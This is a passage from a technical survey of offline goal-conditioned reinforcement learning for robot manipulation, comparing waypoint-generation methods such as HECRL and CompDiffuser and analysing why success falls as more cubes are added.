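Hierarchical Entity-Centric RL (HECRL; Haramati et al., 2026) changes both the network and how it generates waypoints. The low-level policy and value function are Entity Interaction Transformers trained with IQL. A separate diffusion model, adapted from EC-Diffuser, generates the waypoints.

The diffusion model learns from the same recordings. In each training example, the researchers pick a random scene from a trajectory, use a random later scene as the goal, and take the scene 50 steps ahead as the waypoint, or the goal itself if that comes sooner. The model learns which waypoints tend to follow a given scene on the way to a given goal. It does not learn which ones are good, because the recorded arm moves cubes at random, so selection takes place at test time. In the cube tasks, the agent repeats the following steps:

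1. The diffusion model generates 256 candidate waypoints from the current scene s and the goal g.
2. The agent discards every candidate w that seems out of reach, meaning that V(s, w) is not above −30. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a value of −30 corresponds to about 35 steps.
3. It keeps the remaining candidate closest to the goal, which is the one with the highest V(w, g).
4. If even this candidate is no closer to the goal than the current scene, the agent heads straight for the goal.
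5. The low-level policy moves towards the chosen target for 25 steps, and then the agent generates new candidates.

The limit of −30 stands for what the researchers call the policy's competence radius, the distance within which its values are clear enough to act on. Nobody knows this distance in advance. HIQL fixes the spacing of waypoints before training and trains both policies accordingly, whereas HECRL's limit can be adjusted afterwards without retraining. This flexibility requires training the low-level policy on goals at all distances, which may reduce its accuracy, because Zhou, Dong and Kao found that distant training goals make policies worse at reaching near ones.

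The table compares HECRL with the same policy and value function used without waypoints, and with the two agents that represent the scene as a single vector. All numbers are success rates except for Push-Tetris, the task with Tetris-like blocks, where they measure overlap with the targets.

| Task and input | HECRL | Same agent without waypoints | HIQL | Plain IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPP-Cube, exact positions | 82.5% | 51.5% | 48.3% | 34.3% |
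| PPP-Cube, images | 64.3% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Stack-Cube, exact positions | 43.5% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| Scene, images | 61.5% | 53.0% | 8.3% | 17.5% |
| Push-Tetris, images | 61.4% | 31.6% | 5.2% | 3.4% |

HECRL and the agent without waypoints share a policy and a value function, so the difference in their results comes from the waypoints. On PPP-Cube from images, waypoints multiplied the success rate by more than 2.5. The gain was smallest on Scene, where Haramati and colleagues suggest that values are already fairly accurate because the objects have far fewer possible arrangements. On Stack-Cube, EC-Diffuser, which has no value function, did as well as HECRL, with a success rate of 43.8 per cent. The behaviour recorded for that task leads more directly to a goal, which makes it easier to imitate. HECRL also outperformed the agent without waypoints when both were trained on three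 cubes and tested on up to six, although both became much less reliable.

### One cube per waypoint

To find out which parts of HECRL matter, Haramati and colleagues removed them one at a time. One version skips the reachability check and takes the candidate with the highest V(w, g). Another picks a candidate at random. A third replaces the diffusion model with a transformer that learns a single waypoint by weighted regression, as in HIQL.

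| Task and input | Full method | No reachability check | Random candidate | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPP-Cube, exact positions | 82.5% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 67.8% |
| PPP-Cube, images | 64.3% | 46.3% | 57.3% | 55.5% |
| Stack-Cube, exact positions | 43.5% | 35.5% | 28.8% | 9.0% |
| Scene, images | 61.5% | 61.0% | 41.0% | 44.5% |

On PPP-Cube, choosing a waypoint at random from the candidates gave most of the benefit. With image inputs, it raised success from 25.0 to 57.3 per cent, and selection added only another 7 points. With exact positions, selection also cut the average episode from 759 steps to 422, counting failed episodes at their full length. Random waypoints were no better than none on Stack-Cube and were worse than none on Scene.

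The regression version averages different continuations, as the Entity Interaction Transformer did when it imitated varied demonstrations. If three equally common continuations each move a different cube 9 centimetres to its target, their average moves all three cubes 3 centimetres, and none reaches its target.

Haramati and colleagues measured this effect by counting how many of the three cubes had moved in each proposed waypoint, averaged over 400 random pairs of start and goal. On PPP-Cube, the average was 1.36 cubes for the diffusion model and 2.96 for the regression transformer. On Stack-Cube, the averages were 1.04 and 2.82. An MLP trained by regression averaged 2.98 on both tasks, so separate codes for each entity do not prevent averaging.

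Nothing in the training explicitly favours waypoints that move a single cube. In the recordings, the arm handles one cube at a time, and the researchers think the transformer learns to copy most entities unchanged from the current scene and take the others from the goal. The diffusion model's mistakes support this explanation, since it sometimes draws the same cube twice, usually once in its current position and once in its goal position.

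If each waypoint requires moving only one cube, a long task becomes several short ones that resemble the single-cube task. But the other cubes remain on the table, so the policy still has to act sensibly with all of them present.

### Finding a route through a graph

HECRL chooses one waypoint at a time. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead plans the whole route in advance by searching a graph of the recorded states, without a high-level policy.

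Their method first learns a code ψ(s) for every state, such that the straight-line distance between two codes approximates the smallest number of steps between the states. Points on opposite sides of a wall can then have distant codes, which avoids the problem that walls cause for goal swapping. The method assigns each recorded state in turn to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none lies within a set distance. The average code of each cluster becomes a node of the graph, and an edge links any two nodes within that same distance of each other. At test time, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds a series of nodes from start to goal, and a low-level policy travels from one to the next.

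Clustering joins the trajectories. In the earlier five-state example, both policies pass through state 3. Their visits to it fall into the same cluster, so the graph contains the missing route 2 → 3 → 4.

Recordings that wander can add useless nodes, so Baek and colleagues filter the states first. For each state, they compare the direction the recording moved over a fixed number of steps with the direction to the first later state that is truly that many steps away. They keep the state only if the two directions differ by at most about 26 degrees (a cosine of at least about 0.9). On the task they consider most dependent on stitching, their method scored 88.3, while the best earlier method scored 1.0.

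Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so the map cannot represent that a tower is easier to knock over than to rebuild. The number of nodes is also a concern, because each added cube multiplies the combinations of positions that the map has to cover, whereas a maze needs nodes only along its corridors. Baek and colleagues report good results on manipulation tasks as well as mazes, but a map of whole scenes seems poorly suited to many objects.

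### Composing short plans by diffusion

Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, join trajectories without any value function. Their method, CompDiffuser, builds a long plan from short, overlapping pieces τ₁, …, τ_K. It treats the probability of a plan as a product in which each piece depends only on its neighbours:

p(τ | start, goal) ∝ p(τ₁ | start, τ₂) × p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) × … × p(τ_K | τ_K₋₁, goal)

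A single diffusion model learns all these factors from short recordings. The researchers cut each recording into overlapping pieces, add noise, and train the model to remove the noise from one piece, given the noisy ends of the neighbouring pieces. To plan a long route, the method starts with K pieces of pure noise and denoises them together in small steps. The first piece must begin at the start and the last must end at the goal, and the pieces in between gradually come to fit together. A separate network then computes the actions that follow the plan, and the agent replans if it strays too far.

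The method can therefore produce routes much longer than any in its training data, as long as each piece resembles something the model has seen. In OGBench's "stitch" mazes, each recording covers at most 4 blocks, while the test routes are up to 30 blocks long. The next table gives success rates in the ant and humanoid versions.

| Maze | HIQL | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 94% | 96% |
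| Ant, large | 67% | 86% |
| Ant, giant | 21% | 65% |
| Humanoid, medium | 96% | 91% |
| Humanoid, large | 31% | 72% |
| Humanoid, giant | 12% | 67% |

HIQL does well in medium mazes but worse as the routes grow longer, although the five methods without waypoints in the same comparison never succeeded in either giant maze. CompDiffuser also solved every task in Ghugare and colleagues' point mazes. In the largest of these, goal swapping had raised the Decision Transformer's score to 39 per cent. Since CompDiffuser uses no TD updates, these results count against the idea that stitching requires them. Its planner joins the pieces at test time.

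The results in the table depend heavily on a simplification, though. The diffusion model plans only the body's two coordinates on the floor, and the network that computes the actions controls the legs. When Luo and colleagues included the ant's joint positions in the plan, success in the giant maze fell from 65 to 41 per cent, and when they added joint velocities it fell to 28 per cent. Neither addition made a difference in the medium maze. A scene with several cubes also takes many numbers to describe, so long plans for it may have the same problem. In AntSoccer, CompDiffuser outperformed all the other methods, and planning the joints as well helped slightly.

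The agent depends heavily on replanning. When it made only one plan in the giant ant maze, it succeeded 27 per cent of the time. Someone also has to choose the number of pieces, and if there are too many, the route doubles back to use up the spare steps. Luo and colleagues add that errors can accumulate along a long chain until the plan becomes impossible to follow.

Later methods generate waypoints in different ways. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses one network to produce a series of waypoints and then the action, with each waypoint depending on those before it. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates waypoints by diffusion and strengthens the goal's influence on them. This method beats methods without waypoints on most of OGBench's "stitch" datasets, but the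 paper does not present it as a replacement for TD-style stitching in every setting.

### Joining trajectories before the test

Generated states can also improve the training data, so that the final policy needs no waypoints. *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs of recorded fragments a suitable number of steps apart and uses a diffusion model to fill the gap with actions. A learned model of the environment predicts where those actions would lead, and the planner uses any deviation from the intended states to correct the actions. Adding these artificial trajectories raised average scores on OGBench by 9.68 points, or 32.7 per cent, across several learning algorithms.

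In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) generate only goals. Their model takes a recorded state and action and produces a state that the agent might reach later by switching between the policies that collected the data. TD learning makes this possible because the model learns partly from its own predictions for later states. An imitation policy then trains on recorded actions, with imagined goals in half of the examples. Ghugare and colleagues' goal swapping has the same purpose but joins only two trajectories at a time.

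In four point mazes, the imagined goals raised the average success rate of imitation from 31 to 79 per cent. A version of the model trained without TD updates reached 37 per cent, and HIQL reached 30 per cent. Lawson and colleagues also made new "stitch" datasets for the robot arm. Each recording shows one pick-and-place or one button press, but the test requires several in a row. The table gives the success rates.

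| Task | Imagined goals | IQL with goals | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 84% | 63% | 6% |
| Three cubes | 31% | 8% | 0% |
| Puzzle with 16 buttons | 40% | 16% | 0% |

These datasets come closer than any maze to testing whether an agent can combine manipulation skills, and HIQL nearly always fails on them. The methods differ in more than their use of waypoints, so the table does not isolate the effect of waypoints, but it does show that an agent can join recorded manipulations without them. In ant mazes seen through a camera, HIQL stayed ahead, averaging 69 per cent against 56.

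### Waypoints chosen by a faulty value function

Most of these systems rely on learned values or distances to choose their waypoints. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) argues that the waypoints may therefore suffer from the same errors that make long tasks difficult. To check whether a waypoint is within reach, HECRL estimates a short distance, which its value function can do fairly well. But to choose among the reachable waypoints, it has to compare their distances to the final goal, which may be hundreds of steps away.

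In the corridor example, with a goal 1,000 steps away and σ = 0.1, a policy without waypoints errs 49 per cent of the time, and no waypoint spacing brings the bound on wrong actions below 47 per cent. Two levels of decisions are then no longer enough. One remedy is to improve the values that the high-level policy uses. According to *Selective Reward Stimulation*, a method called OTA can do this with TD updates that span several actions, so that reward information has fewer steps to travel.

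Searching more candidates can make the problem worse, because the highest of many uncertain values is usually an overestimate. If 256 waypoints were equally good and their values had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest value would be about 2.8 standard deviations too high on average. Haramati and colleagues found that HECRL worked equally well with 64 to 256 candidates, but that using more could lower its success by producing waypoints with overestimated values. Shortest-path search has a similar weakness, because one false edge through a wall can make an impossible route look shortest.

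The experiments with random candidates show that the objection matters most when a task's steps must happen in a particular order. On PPP-Cube, nearly any reachable change puts the arm where it can make progress, so waypoints help even when the value function isn't used to choose them. Stacking has to be done in order, and in Scene a locked drawer must be unlocked before it can open. On these tasks, the agent gained nothing from waypoints unless its value function could pick out the useful ones.

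## Why success falls as entities are added

Waypoints raised success at every number of cubes in the 2026 tests by Haramati and colleagues, but success still fell steeply as the number grew. If the main cause is that tasks become longer, waypoints or better value estimates should slow the decline. If the main cause is that scenes with more cubes differ from those the network was trained on, a better way of combining entities should help. The task itself may also get harder because a crowded table leaves less room to work, in which case even an agent trained on crowded tables would do worse.

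Haramati and colleagues trained HECRL, the agent with waypoints, on three cubes and tested it on one to six. The next table gives its success rates. The last two columns are rough calculations explained below.

| Cubes | Exact positions | Images | If each cube fails 3% of the time | If each pair adds a fixed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 94.5% | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 77.0% | 94% | 91% |
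| 3 (as in training) | 82.5% | 64.3% | 91% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 38.3% | 89% | 72% |
| 5 | 49.0% | 19.3% | 86% | 61% |
| 6 | 25.7% | 9.5% | 83% | 50% |

### Longer tasks

More cubes mean more chances to fail. With exact positions, HECRL fails in 3 per cent of episodes with a single cube. If it failed on each cube independently at that rate, it would complete 0.97² = 94 per cent of episodes with two cubes, which is almost exactly the measured rate. With six cubes it would complete 83 per cent, more than three times the measured rate.

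The single-cube rate may be too high a baseline, because a lone cube has nothing in its way. Treating six cubes as two three-cube tasks in a row gives an expected success rate of 0.825² = 68 per cent. The share of sub-goals met gives a lower estimate. It was 88.0 per cent with three cubes, and if it stayed the same with six and failures were independent, the agent would complete 0.88⁶ = 46 per cent of episodes. That is still nearly twice the measured 25.7 per cent, so HECRL must place each cube less reliably when there are more of them.

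The agent's failures on individual cubes cluster in the same episodes, so they are not independent. In the 17.5 per cent of three-cube episodes that failed, about two of the three cubes were out of place on average. An arm that gets stuck equally often on its first, second or third cube, and never recovers, would leave an average of exactly two out of place. For a given share of sub-goals completed, clustering raises the share of episodes that succeed, which makes the low success rate with six cubes harder to explain by compounding alone.

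The time limit is also an unlikely cause. Haramati and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps for three cubes, 1,200 for four, 1,500 for five and 2,000 for six, or 300 to 333 steps per cube. With three cubes and exact positions, HECRL took 422 steps on average, counting failed episodes at the full 1,000, so successful episodes averaged about 300. At that pace, six cubes would take about 600 of the 2,000 steps allowed.

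Long tasks could still reduce success by making value estimates unreliable. HECRL uses waypoints to limit this problem, and EC-Diffuser learns no values. If poor value estimates over long distances caused the extra losses with six cubes, both agents should lose less than an agent that relies on values without waypoints. The table compares each agent's six-cube score with the square of its three-cube score.

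| Agent and input | Three cubes | Three-cube rate squared | Six cubes | Six cubes ÷ squared rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECRL, exact positions | 82.5% | 68.1% | 25.7% | 0.38 |
| Same agent without waypoints, exact positions | 51.5% | 26.5% | 10.5% | 0.40 |
| EC-Diffuser, exact positions | 44.8% | 20.1% | 8.8% | 0.44 |
| HECRL, images | 64.3% | 41.3% | 9.5% | 0.23 |
| Same agent without waypoints, images | 25.0% | 6.3% | 1.5% | 0.24 |

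The agents' success rates differ greatly with three cubes, but agents given the same kind of input fall short of the squared rate by a similar factor. The figures are noisy, particularly the 10.5 per cent, which has a standard deviation of 6.1 points across training runs, but they suggest that value learning affects overall success more than it affects the loss from extra cubes. The loss is larger with images, so part of it probably comes from difficulty recognising the cubes.

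### Crowding

Three cubes form 3 pairs and six cubes form 15, so the opportunities for one cube to get in the way of another grow faster than the number of cubes. The last column of the first table assumes that each cube fails 3 per cent of the time by itself and that each pair adds a fixed risk of about 3.3 per cent, chosen to match the measured success rate with three cubes. These assumptions give a predicted success rate of 50 per cent with six cubes. This simple form of crowding could explain much of the decline, but not all of it.

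Real crowding may be worse than the calculation assumes, because a gripper needs a gap of a certain width and several neighbours can jointly close it. Zhou and colleagues' tests with collisions show that interference matters, but the HECRL tests do not isolate its effect, because crowding increases with the number of cubes.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Some results are hard to explain by either longer tasks or crowding. In Push-Tetris, HECRL trained on images of three blocks and covered an average of 61.4 per cent of the target area with either two or three blocks. With one block, the shortest and least crowded task, it covered only 8.0 per cent. Without waypoints, the same agent's coverage fell from 31.6 to 6.6 per cent. The cause must lie in what the agent learned, either in its policy or the model that turns images into particles. However, the effect is not universal, because HECRL did very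 well with a single cube (see the first table).

Stacking results also indicate that how far success falls depends on the agent. HECRL and EC-Diffuser both stacked three cubes about 44 per cent of the time, but with four cubes HECRL succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time and EC-Diffuser 1.5 per cent. Both faced the same physical task, so the task can't explain the difference.

Success can also fall steeply without a steep rise in the network's errors. Even if the errors grow only linearly, as in the theorem on attention, they could eventually make the agent choose wrongly in many scenes at once.

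### Sums and averages

A network has to combine the codes of all the entities, and each way of combining them has its own weakness when the number of entities changes. Deep Sets adds the codes, so if an entry averages 0.5 per cube, the total is about 1.5 with three cubes and 3 with six. The output network was trained on totals around 1.5, and that training doesn't determine its output at 3. This may be why Zhou and colleagues' larger output network did worse with five or six cubes than a single linear layer. A linear layer given twice the total returns twice the action, which still points in the same direction.

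An average stays in the same range as entities are added, but each entity counts for less. If moving one cube changes its entry by 0.6, the average changes by 0.2 with three cubes and by 0.1 with six. An output network trained on three cubes then has to react to a signal half as strong as in training.

Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, give a general condition for when a model carries over to larger inputs. It must return matching outputs for a small input and any larger input that counts as equivalent, and similar inputs must produce similar outputs. What counts as equivalent depends on the task. They discuss two main cases:

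- With zero-padding, (1, 2) is equivalent to (1, 2, 0, 0). The sum is 3 for both, but the average falls from 1.5 to 0.75.
- With duplication, (1, 2) is equivalent to (1, 1, 2, 2). The average is 1.5 for both, but the sum doubles from 3 to 6.

A cube that is already on its target and out of the way is much like a zero, because the arm should ignore it. A network that sums the cubes' codes can ignore finished cubes if it learns to give them a code of zero. But six cubes that all need moving are not equivalent to any three-cube scene under either rule, so the theory gives no guarantee for them.

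### Attention that spreads out

Self-attention computes a weighted average, so duplicating every entity leaves its output unchanged, but adding irrelevant entities changes it. The softmax function turns scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Even an entity with a score of 0 adds exp(0) = 1 to that sum, which reduces the weight of every other entity.

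Suppose the relevant cube has an attention score of 3 and the others have a score of 0. With N cubes, the relevant cube's weight is e³ / (e³ + N − 1), which is 0.91 with three cubes, 0.80 with six and 0.65 with twelve. If the relevant cube is 30 centimetres from the gripper and the others are 10 centimetres away on average, attention returns a distance of about 28 centimetres with three cubes, 26 with six and 23 with twelve. Later layers therefore receive a less accurate distance as cubes are added, even though the relevant cube has not moved.

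Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this dispersion is unavoidable when scores are bounded. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest score, and let θ be the temperature, a number by which the softmax divides all scores. Every weight among n items then satisfies

(1/n) exp(−δ/θ) ≤ weight ≤ (1/n) exp(δ/θ)

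The upper limit on an item's attention weight comes from assuming the highest possible score for that item and the lowest possible score for all n terms in the softmax denominator. As n grows, the upper and lower limits both shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/n. The scores are proven to be bounded in a transformer whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary. The proof uses the vocabulary only to keep the inputs within a bounded range, so it should also apply when the inputs describe cubes on a table.

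A small network with one attention operation was trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its attention was sharp on sets of the training size, but as the number of items was repeatedly doubled at test time, the attention weights spread out until they were nearly equal.

However, the theorem's upper limit is informative only for large numbers of entities. With δ = 3 and θ = 1, the limit is about 20/n, which exceeds 1 for up to 20 entities and so does not constrain the weights for six cubes. At small numbers, the effect depends on the spread of the scores. Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.69 in Gemma 2B, a language model. With that spread, increasing the number of entities from three to six would reduce the weight of a single relevant entity only from 0.993 to 0.983. Robot policies may have smaller spreads, but these would have to be measured.

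The results from images also suggest that dispersion is not the main cause. Haramati and colleagues increased the number of particles per camera from 20 to 30 for six cubes, so attention compared 1.5 times as many entities. With exact positions, the number of entities, counting the arm, rose from four to seven, a factor of 1.75. If dispersion were the main cause, success should have fallen less with images, but it fell more.

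A temperature of zero would remove dispersion by giving all the weight to the highest score, but Veličković and colleagues note that large transformers trained this way tend to work badly. Switching to zero after training is also risky. A network can only produce sharp attention by learning large weights, and these make the wrong item more likely to get the highest score in an unfamiliar scene. Veličković and colleagues instead propose adapting the temperature at test time, which they call an ad hoc remedy.

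### Delivery routes

Vehicle routing gives a more direct test of these mechanisms. In *From Comparison to Selection*, Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attention network to plan delivery routes. Each vehicle carries up to 30 units, each customer needs between 1 and 9, and the aim is the shortest total distance. They trained separate models on 20, 50 and 100 customers, and measured how much longer a model's routes were than those of a model trained on the number of customers used in the test.

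| Trained on | Tested on 20 customers | Tested on 50 | Tested on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 2.18% | 5.23% |
| 50 | 2.61% | 0% | 0.55% |
| 100 | 7.77% | 1.58% | 0% |

For every pair of sizes, transfer from the larger size to the smaller was worse than transfer from the smaller to the larger. Task length cannot explain this, because a problem with 20 customers takes fewer decisions than one with 100. As with the single block in Push-Tetris, an agent can struggle with an easier task if it was not trained on problems of that size.

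Two of the three causes Lassoued and colleagues examined are density and dispersion. Density rises with the number of customers because they all lie in a square of the same size. The average distance to the nearest neighbour falls from 0.124 of the square's side with 20 customers to 0.052 with 100. The researchers measured dispersion by how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next stops. On 100 customers, it was about twice as high for the model trained on 20 as for the one trained on 100. But on 20 customers it was highest for the model trained on 100, although a softmax over fewer items should be sharper. The measure therefore seems to reflect unfamiliarity as well as dispersion.

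The third cause is dilution. The network averages the codes of all locations into a summary of the whole problem, which it uses at every step. The variance of this summary between problems fell from about 0.0014 with 20 customers to between 0.0003 and 0.0004 with 100, close to the fivefold drop expected if the codes were independent. With many customers, the network therefore receives nearly the same summary for every problem.

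They then tested a correction for each mechanism inside the network. They countered dispersion by multiplying the attention scores by log n / log n_train, where n is the current number of customers and n_train the number in training. This required no retraining and reduced the gap when moving from 20 to 100 customers by 1.41 percentage points, or about a quarter. They countered dilution by replacing the plain average with a learned weighted average, which reduced the gap when moving from 100 to 20 customers by 0.91 points but increased the gap when moving from 20 to 100 by 0.41. Both mechanisms therefore contribute to the loss, but each correction removed only a limited part of it.

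A small gap can be misleading. An encoder that weights all other locations equally reduced the gap between training on 20 customers and training on 100 to 2.17 per cent, but its routes were longer than the original network's (25.7 against 25.4). The gap was small partly because this encoder also did worse than the original when trained directly on 100 customers.

### Graph colouring and pursuit

Doubling the number of entities barely lowers performance in some tasks. In *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026) trained a cooperative team of agents, one at each node of a network. Each agent picks a set of colours, earning more reward for picking more colours and losing reward when its neighbours pick the same ones. All agents share one policy and exchange messages with their neighbours. After training on random networks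 of 5,000 nodes, the team performed about as well on networks of 10,000.

This is the best transfer among these examples, but the test differs from the cube test in several ways. Each node has three neighbours on average at both sizes, so the larger network is no more crowded. Every node has its own agent, whereas one robot arm has to move all the cubes. The reward is an average over nodes, so it does not fall just because there are more places to make a mistake. If each node independently made the right choice 99.9 per cent of the time, the average would be the same at both sizes, but a success rate that required every node to be right would fall from 0.7 per cent with 5,000 nodes to 0.005 per cent with 10,000.

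Averages also differ less between large sets than between small ones. If positions are random with standard deviation σ, the average position in a three-cube scene typically differs from that in a six-cube scene by about 0.7σ. Between sets of 5,000 and 10,000, the typical difference is less than 0.02σ. For a network that relies on averages, doubling from three to six is therefore a much bigger change than doubling from 5,000 to 10,000.

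In *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) enlarged the map instead of the team. Two pursuers chase an evader through a network of streets, and succeed if one of them gets next to it within 128 steps. The researchers trained the policy on 152 maps averaging 152 nodes, then tested it on unseen maps of real places and on versions of those maps with roughly four times as many nodes. From the smaller to the larger versions, success stayed at 99 per cent on a downtown map, fell from 98 to 89 per cent around Times Square and from 66 to 57 per cent around the Sagrada Família, and rose from 62 to 71 per cent along the Hollywood Walk of Fame.

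Capture is all-or-nothing, so partial credit cannot explain this result. The policy still worked with about 900 nodes, even though one layer of the network applies softmax attention to every node on the map. But the training maps came in two sizes, about 100 and 500 nodes, and there were always two pursuers. The test therefore shows that a policy can work on larger maps than it was trained on, but it does not show whether a policy can work with more pursuers.

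### Whether local decisions explain the difference

One explanation for these differences is locality. If the best action depends only on a few nearby entities, and their number stays the same, the situations a policy faces in a larger scene still resemble those in training. Graph colouring fits this well, because Rashwan and colleagues define the task so that each agent's reward and next state depend only on its neighbours and any variables that all agents share. Routing fits partly, since the next stop is often close by, but adding customers to a fixed square makes it denser. On a crowded table, a robot arm's best action also depends on more neighbouring objects. Mattes and colleagues designed their method, which extrapolated to thirty cubes, to make each decision local.

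Hub-heavy networks are a partial test of this explanation. A few nodes have very many neighbours, so influence spreads quickly and decisions are less local. Rashwan and colleagues took the policy trained on ordinary random networks and tested it on hub-heavy ones with 1,000 nodes, where it outperformed a policy trained on hub-heavy networks. A fixed number of neighbours is therefore not essential, although the policy still worked by passing messages between neighbours.

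Pursuit is a clearer exception, because the right move depends on an evader who may be far away. Lu and colleagues gave every node its shortest-path distance to each pursuer and to the evader. When they replaced these distances with plain coordinates and markers for the agents, performance on unseen maps dropped considerably. With the distances as input, a pursuer can take the whole map into account by comparing only the few streets next to it. The relational planning networks had no such input, so their number of layers limited the distance over which they could use information.

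*Going with the Flow* also deals with a global quantity, although it involves prediction rather than control. Kempinski and Kachman (2025) trained graph networks to estimate how much each agent contributes to the flow through a network, averaged over all possible coalitions. They report good transfer to new sizes and structures, but each possible link in their flow networks exists with a probability of at least 50 per cent. Nearly all nodes are therefore within two steps of each other, so a graph network needs only a few layers to pass information between them.

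Locality therefore helps but does not seem to be necessary. In all the successful cases, the inputs to each decision keep roughly the same meaning and range as entities are added, either because the task is local or because the designer supplied a suitable summary. This explanation is tentative, because it rests on a comparison of only a few tasks with different scores and training methods.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

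The cube tests change the amount of work, the number of entities and the crowding all at once. An experiment could vary them separately, using an agent trained on three cubes:

- To vary only the work, keep six cubes on the table and change how many start away from their targets, from one to six.
- To vary only the number, use three cubes that need moving and add up to three finished ones in a far corner, where they cannot get in the way.
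- To vary only the crowding, move the same finished cubes from the corner to the middle of the table.

In another version of the second test, the finished cubes could stay in the corner while the experimenter deletes them from the network's input. If success falls when the network receives the extra cubes and recovers when it doesn't, the drop comes from how the network processes them. Rescaling the attention scores would then show how much of the drop comes from dispersion. Running the tests once with exact positions as input and once with images would separate errors in choosing actions from errors in recognising cubes.

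Training a second agent on six cubes, with the same amount of data, would show how hard six cubes are even for an agent that has practised with them. If it also succeeded only about a quarter of the time, most of the decline would come from the task or the difficulty of learning it, and better extrapolation could not raise success much. If it came close to the 68 per cent predicted by compounding, most of the loss that compounding doesn't explain would be due to the first agent's unfamiliarity with that number of cubes.

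## Whether larger networks and pretraining can replace built-in structure

Most of the methods so far depend on structure that a designer chose, such as weights shared between cubes, distances that obey the triangle inequality or a separate policy for waypoints. The alternative is to make a plain network much larger or train it on far more data. Bortkiewicz and colleagues note that this has produced generalisation in other areas of machine learning, and suggest it could also produce stitching.

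Neither a larger network nor more recordings of three cubes can determine what an agent should do with six, although a larger network may change which function the agent learns among those that fit the data. Pretraining can add information, because text, pictures or data from other robots may include scenes with six objects or instructions with two parts.

### Five agents on a grid

Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained five agents on their grid of boxes. Two use a deep Q-network (DQN), which receives a reward of 1 when every box is on a target. Two use C-learning, which estimates how likely the agent is to reach a goal with a classifier. DQN and C-learning each have a TD version and a Monte Carlo version. The fifth agent uses contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), a Monte Carlo method based on the contrastive learning described earlier. In most experiments the critic was an MLP with two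 hidden layers of 256 units.

In the Quarters test, where the boxes have to reach the diagonally opposite quarter, the researchers compared the TD version of DQN with CRL and Monte Carlo C-learning. With one box on a 6 by 6 grid, DQN was nearly perfect in both training and test. The two Monte Carlo agents did much worse in the test than in training, which fits the usual argument for TD learning. With more boxes, only DQN had a useful success rate in the test, but that rate fell steadily to 0 per cent with four boxes.

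An inability to stitch does not fully explain the failure with four boxes. As boxes were added, the researchers saw the agents fail more often in unfamiliar arrangements. The agents also act partly at random, even in tests. The researchers set the randomness to about that of an even choice among three of the six actions, which probably leads to more unfamiliar arrangements. They suggest developing methods that keep an agent close to the states it knows.

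Monte Carlo agents did much better in the Few-to-Many test, where some boxes start on their targets during training but none do during testing. CRL performed well with four boxes on a 5 by 5 grid after training that required moving only three of them. With three boxes, one already in place during training, four of the five agents had a fairly small generalisation gap, and the TD version of DQN had almost none. The exception was the Monte Carlo version of DQN, which the researchers think explored too little. The gap widened for both TD and Monte Carlo agents when more boxes started on their targets during training.

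Monte Carlo updates don't join trajectories, so the researchers think the stitching happens in the network's internal representations. If the network represents similar situations in similar ways, what it learns about one state-goal pair also affects its estimates for others. Few-to-Many makes this relatively easy because every arrangement of boxes is familiar.

### A much larger critic

The researchers then replaced the critic with two residual blocks, each with four layers of 1,024 units. A residual block adds its input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Each layer has about a million weights (1,024 × 1,024), so the eight layers have about 8.4 million. The small critic has about 66,000 weights between its two hidden layers.

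In Few-to-Many with three boxes, the larger critic raised test success and narrowed the generalisation gap for both TD and Monte Carlo learning. The Monte Carlo version of DQN, the TD version of C-learning and CRL gained the most. Critic size made more difference than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that TD learning may matter less for stitching as networks grow.

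The conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. The larger critic was tested only in Few-to-Many, where most Monte Carlo agents already did well with the small one, and not in Quarters, where the learning rule mattered most. It also used a different activation function and applied normalisation at a different point, so some of the gain may not come from size.

They also compared CRL with a version that measures the distance between codes with a quasimetric, which can be different in each direction. With three boxes on 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 grids, the quasimetric version learned more slowly, succeeded less often and had a wider generalisation gap. They think this is because every route on the grid takes as many steps backwards as forwards, so the extra flexibility has no benefit. The network could in principle still represent the right distances, since a symmetric distance is a valid quasimetric,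 but it has to learn that the asymmetric part should be zero. Myers and colleagues found an advantage for quasimetric networks in mazes and with a simulated ant, so the grid result does not show how they would perform on a table where some actions are hard to undo.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their grid is small, the actions are discrete, the rewards are sparse, and they tested only a few popular algorithms. Their agents choose actions directly from the critic's values, without a separate policy network. A robot arm has infinitely many actions and usually needs such a network, which may generalise differently from the critic.

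The experiments also provide little evidence about extrapolation, because the number of boxes is the same in training and test. The critic's input has one number for each grid square, so its length does not depend on the number of boxes, and it contains no list of boxes that could be reordered. The plain critic therefore gets two of the benefits of an entity-based network from its input format. The plain networks in the robot-arm experiments with exact positions had neither benefit.

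### A billion transitions and eight cubes

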